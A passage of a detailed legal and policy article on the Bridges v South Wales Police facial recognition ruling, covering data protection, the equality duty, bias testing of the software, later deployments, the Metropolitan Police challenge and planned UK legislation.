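The judgment still leaves some room to limit mass scanning. Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* concluded that the police could use AFR Locate again once they had narrower policies and adequate assessments, but doubted that a court would let them run every CCTV feed in the country through it. One possible reason is that a permanent network would scan the same people repeatedly and reveal their movements, so the effect on each person would no longer be negligible. That argument would not help someone who objected to a single scan of a very large crowd. Yarrow expected lawyers to cite the passage on multiplication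 often in future cases about mass surveillance.

### The data protection grounds

Bridges had already won an important point on data protection in 2019. The police argued that they processed personal data only about people on the watchlist, because they could not name anyone else. Haddon-Cave and Swift held that a template is personal data because it distinguishes one person from everyone else, even if the police do not know the person's name. They also held that the system processed sensitive data about everyone it scanned.

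The police therefore needed a data protection impact assessment, which has to set out the risks to people's rights and the measures to deal with them. The High Court thought the force's assessment was adequate. On appeal, Bridges's lawyers said the assessment failed to recognise either the personal data or the Article 8 rights of people not on a watchlist. Squires left this ground to his written argument, and the Information Commissioner's barrister, Gerry Facenna QC, argued it at the hearing.

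The Court of Appeal rejected some of their criticisms of the assessment, which did discuss privacy and made clear that the police meant to scan as many people as possible. But the assessment assumed that the scanning would comply with Article 8. The court had found that the "who" and "where" gaps in the rules gave officers too much discretion, so the force could not have properly assessed or dealt with the resulting risks. The assessment was therefore inadequate. Two High Court judges later made the same legal mistake as the force, but that did not change this result. Because the court decided the issue on this basis, its judgment gives little guidance on how thorough an assessment must be when the rules themselves are adequate.

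Bridges lost his other data protection ground, which concerned the policy document that the police must have when they process sensitive data. Haddon-Cave and Swift had called the force's document "brief and lacking in detail" but had declined to decide whether it was good enough. Bridges argued that they had to decide, because without a proper document the processing was unlawful.

The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge to the policy document, noting that both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force. The timing cannot fully explain the decision, because the court applied the same Act's duty to carry out an impact assessment to the force's continuing use of the cameras. The Information Commissioner's view probably mattered more. She supported Bridges on the rules and the impact assessment but considered the policy document just about sufficient. She published guidance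 on such documents in November 2019, after the High Court judgment, and the force revised its own to take account of it.

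## Whether the police had checked for bias, and what the ruling changed

Bridges's last ground of appeal concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He alleged that the force had never properly found out whether its software was more likely to misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities. He did not allege that the software was biased, or that the force had discriminated against anyone.

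South Wales Police assessed the cameras' effect on equality in April 2017, before first using them. The assessment raised no concerns, and the force never carried out another. In their written case, Bridges's lawyers complained that it considered only direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of their race or sex. It overlooked indirect discrimination, where a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. At the hearing, however, according to the Court of Appeal, Dan Squires QC argued mainly that the force was still in breach of its duty to consider equality because that duty is a continuing one.

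### The evidence on bias

Anil Jain, a computer science professor at Michigan State University, gave expert evidence for Bridges. He explained that if the faces used to train facial recognition software are imbalanced, the software can produce more false alerts for one group, or miss more of the people police are looking for. To check for this, the force would at least have to know how many people of each sex and race were in the training data, and it apparently did not.

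Paul Roberts, in charge of facial recognition products at the supplier, NEC, replied that the company had used roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. But he said NEC could not release the exact make-up and sources of the data because they were commercially sensitive. Jain did not think these assurances ruled out bias, but he accepted that, without the data, he could not say whether the South Wales system was biased.

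The force's own figures came from PC Dominic Edgell, who reviewed its deployments between June 2017, after the Champions League final, and June 2018. The system had produced 290 alerts, 208 of them false. For men, 124 of 188 alerts were false (66 per cent), and for women, 84 of 102 (82 per cent). Of the false alerts, 98.5 per cent were of people recorded as white north European, almost the same proportion as among correct alerts. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

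That was a generous reading of the figures for women, though the figures may have had explanations other than bias. Many of the women's false alerts involved two people with such generic features that the software matched them unusually often. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb". A watchlist with few women would also produce few correct alerts for women, which would raise the share that were false even if the software treated both sexes alike.

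The bigger problem was that Edgell had figures only for people who set off an alert. To test for bias, he needed to know how many people of each sex and ethnicity had walked past. The following figures are invented to show why:

| Passers-by | Number | False alerts | Share of all false alerts | False alerts per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,000 | 20 | 91% | 2 |
| Others | 200 | 2 | 9% | 10 |

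Nearly all the false alerts could be for white people even if the error rate for everyone else were five times higher. The force could not supply the numbers needed to compare error rates, because the system deleted the data of almost everyone it scanned. The Court of Appeal accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias, and that this needed testing.

### Why the two courts disagreed

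In the High Court, Haddon-Cave and Swift had found "an air of unreality" about the equality claim. Nobody had suggested that in April 2017 the force knew, or should have known, that its software might discriminate indirectly, and there was still no firm evidence that it did. Jain had said the force would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased without knowing the training data. The judges replied that the opposite was also true. They also relied on the officer who checked each alert before anyone acted on it, and on the force's continuing review of the trial.

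The Court of Appeal thought this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists to make authorities look for information they might otherwise miss, so the force could not rely on a lack of evidence when it had not looked. The judges traced the duty to the 1999 report of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which found institutional racism in the police. They said public concern about relations between the police and ethnic minorities had not diminished since.

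The officer's check did not fulfil the duty, because the duty is about how an authority reaches its decisions, and the force learned nothing about bias in the software by checking individual alerts. The judges added that people make mistakes too, which is why juries in criminal trials hear warnings about identification evidence. They thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer Bridges's claim. It was trialling the software, which if anything made it more important to gather the information.

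The court did not say what kind of test would have been enough. It required reasonable steps, and it accepted that an authority can decide how much weight to give the effect on equality once it has rigorously considered that effect. A force that tested its software, found some bias and used it anyway might therefore comply with this duty, although it could face a separate claim for discrimination.

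### The declaration and the reactions to it

The Court of Appeal made a declaration in three parts:

1. The force's use of live facial recognition on 21 December 2017 and 27 March 2018, and its ongoing use, engaged Article 8 and was not in accordance with the law.
2. As a consequence, the data protection impact assessment for its ongoing use did not comply with section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018.
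3. The force did not comply with the public sector equality duty before or during its use of the technology on those two days, or in its ongoing use.

The two sides could not agree on the wording, and the court chose the police's version because it reflected the judgment more accurately. They did agree that Bridges needed no other remedy, so he received no damages.

Liberty called the judgment a major victory and repeated its demand for a ban. Its solicitor, Megan Goulding, said facial recognition discriminates against people of colour, which went further than the court had. Chief Constable Matt Jukes said the force could work with the judgment, and South Wales Police did not appeal. His view was closer than Liberty's to that of Yarrow, who called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory, and that of the Police Law Blog, which predicted that the cameras could return.

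The equality ruling nevertheless mattered beyond South Wales. The judges hoped that every force planning to use live facial recognition would first make sure everything reasonable had been done to exclude racial or gender bias.

### Testing the software

South Wales Police stopped using the live cameras for a time. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) attributed the pause to the judgment, while Williams (2025), in *How effective has facial recognition been in south Wales?*, attributed a gap in 2021 to the pandemic. Both probably contributed, since the force mostly used the cameras at large events.

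At the end of 2021 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, won a contract to test the software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, avoided the problem with Edgell's figures. People whose ethnicity, sex and age he knew walked through the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. He then replayed the footage against a watchlist of their own pictures to see how often the software recognised them, and against 178,000 pictures of other people to see how often it confused them with someone else.

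At a threshold of 0.60, the default setting, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time. With a list of 1,000, typical of South Wales, about one passer-by in 60,000 would set off a false alert. With 10,000, closer to the Metropolitan Police's lists, it would be about one in 6,000. Whether the false alerts fell evenly on different groups depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | People in the test who set off false alerts | Difference between ethnic groups |
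|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None | None |
| 0.62 | One | Not statistically significant |
| 0.60 | Seven | Not statistically significant |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More than at 0.60 | Significant, with more Black people affected |

Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible. His results are good evidence that false alerts are rare at that setting, but weaker evidence that they are spread evenly across demographic groups, because only a large difference would show up among seven people.

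In 2017 South Wales Police often ran its cameras at settings below 0.60. It was using older versions of the software, so this test doesn't show that those deployments were biased. But the risk that Bridges wanted the force to investigate was clearly real, and it arose at settings the force had used.

According to ITV News, Chief Constable Jeremy Vaughan said the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology did not discriminate by gender, age or race. Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch, however, said it confirmed significant race and sex biases that the police could use settings to reduce. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), was more careful than either, reporting only that at some settings the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

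In June 2023, Chief Inspector Scott Lloyd of South Wales Police told a group of Welsh Parliament members that the force might accept lower accuracy to find a particular target if it had an intelligence case for doing so, according to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. Such a search could return the software to the range of settings where Mansfield found more errors for Black people.

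A single test also cannot permanently satisfy a continuing duty. Roberts had told the court that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. Digital Watch's *Live facial recognition rolled out in Cardiff policing operation* named the current version as NeoFace M40, while Mansfield described the software he tested as NeoFace V4. The force would need to show that his results still apply to the software it uses now.

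In late 2025, a similar problem emerged in another police system, a different product from the live system in South Wales. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office said it had just learned of historical bias in the algorithm that forces used to search still pictures in the Police National Database. It was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier. According to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police chiefs updated their equality assessments, and the government asked for an inspection.

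### How the cameras returned to South Wales

Vaughan announced in April 2023 that the force would resume using live facial recognition. But police had already deployed it live in Cardiff the previous summer, when Mansfield's test took place alongside the deployments.

By then, according to Lloyd, the government had amended the national Surveillance Camera Code in August 2021 to reflect parts of the judgment, and South Wales Police had changed its own policies. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, had also issued guidance. According to Williams, it covers when forces may use live facial recognition and whom they may look for. Other forces also took account of the ruling. The British Transport Police's *LFR Policy* (2026), for example, refers officers to a separate legal document on the changes that followed it.

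ITV News reported in 2023 that the watchlists contained suspects whom the police thought likely to be where the cameras were in use. That would solve much of the "who" and "where" problem, because the list would have to fit the location. By June 2026, the lists included wanted people, high-risk missing people, and people who might endanger themselves or others, according to *Live facial recognition team to patrol Cardiff city centre* (Gregory, 2026). These categories are narrower than the old one for anyone of intelligence interest, though the last still leaves room for judgement.

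The force's reasons for choosing a place can still be broad. Lee Jones, chief executive to the Police and Crime Commissioner, said the force decided on each deployment individually, and gave a Harry Styles concert as an example. Open Rights Group reported his reasons, which could apply to almost any large pop concert: the young audience might attract sex offenders, the event could be a terrorist target, and missing people might turn up.

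The Information Commissioner's Office audited South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police in 2025. In *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*, the office's deputy commissioner, Keaney (2025), wrote that trained staff checked matches and that the forces used a formal application before each live deployment to assess whether it was necessary and proportionate. She added that the audit looked mainly at governance, did not examine the technology in detail, and did not amount to approval for other forces to use it.

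Williams reported in August 2025 that no false alert had led officers to intervene in the previous five years, compared with 21 such interventions in each of 2018 and 2019. He counted more than 150 deployments and 93 arrests since 2017. Two years earlier, Lloyd had counted 70 deployments and 75 arrests. If they counted the same way, the next 80 or so deployments led to only about 18 arrests.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

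The courts considered the subject again in a case from London. In February 2024 police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the cameras wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. That May he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on facial recognition. Their barristers included Squires and Aidan Wills, who had represented Bridges.

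The force adopted a new policy in September 2024, during the case. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credited the legal action for this, and said the policy had removed victims and associates of listed people from the watchlist categories. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, an article on the blog of a barristers' chambers that acted for the police, noted that the force had planned a review before the claimants issued their claim. It added that the force had a big advantage over South Wales Police because it could read the Bridges judgment and see what had troubled the court.

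Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police could use live facial recognition in principle. Relying on Bridges, they argued that the Metropolitan Police's new policy still gave officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. Two judges rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the summary of the High Court of Justice's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), they applied the Bridges principles but found the force's rules materially different from those in Bridges. The force can use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present.

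The Metropolitan Police's hotspot rule shows how widely such a policy can let a force use the cameras. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the force divides London into hexagons, scores each one on three years of crime data, and treats the top quarter in each local command area as hotspots. It also draws on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. They argued that parts of the policy, taken on their own, could justify using the cameras in more than half of London. The judges replied that a power can be broad as long as rules prevent officers from using it arbitrarily. A force can therefore meet the standard set in Bridges by writing detailed criteria, even if those criteria allow it to scan many people. According to Big Brother Watch, the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025.

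The equality duty played almost no part because the claimants did not bring a challenge under it, which Page called a missed opportunity. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality either, and the judges dismissed questions about permanent cameras as speculation. Yet the force had already tried fixed cameras in Croydon, and two months later SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the force would install them in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In the six-month Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, roughly five times the rate that Bridges's lawyers had estimated for South Wales.

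The Metropolitan Police paid Thompson to settle his separate claim for damages. Page wrote in May 2026 that he intended to appeal against the ruling on the policy, and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal.

### Plans for a law

The government is now planning the specific legislation that the courts did not require. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In July, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told a parliamentary committee that a police reform bill would put the existing case law and police powers into statute, with clearer rules and independent oversight. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that she was still working out the details. Big Brother Watch welcomed the proposed law but objected to the government's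 plan for a fivefold increase in facial recognition.

In its response to the consultation, Liberty asked for a law modelled on the EU's AI Act, with the strictest conditions for the most intrusive uses. The law would list the purposes for which police could use the technology and require independent authorisation, under a properly funded and independent oversight body. In 2019 Liberty had rejected regulation and called for a ban. It may still want a ban, but its proposals are now much closer to what Bridges's lawyers asked for in court. The Information Commissioner had also called for independent authorisation, but the Court of Appeal did not adopt that demand.
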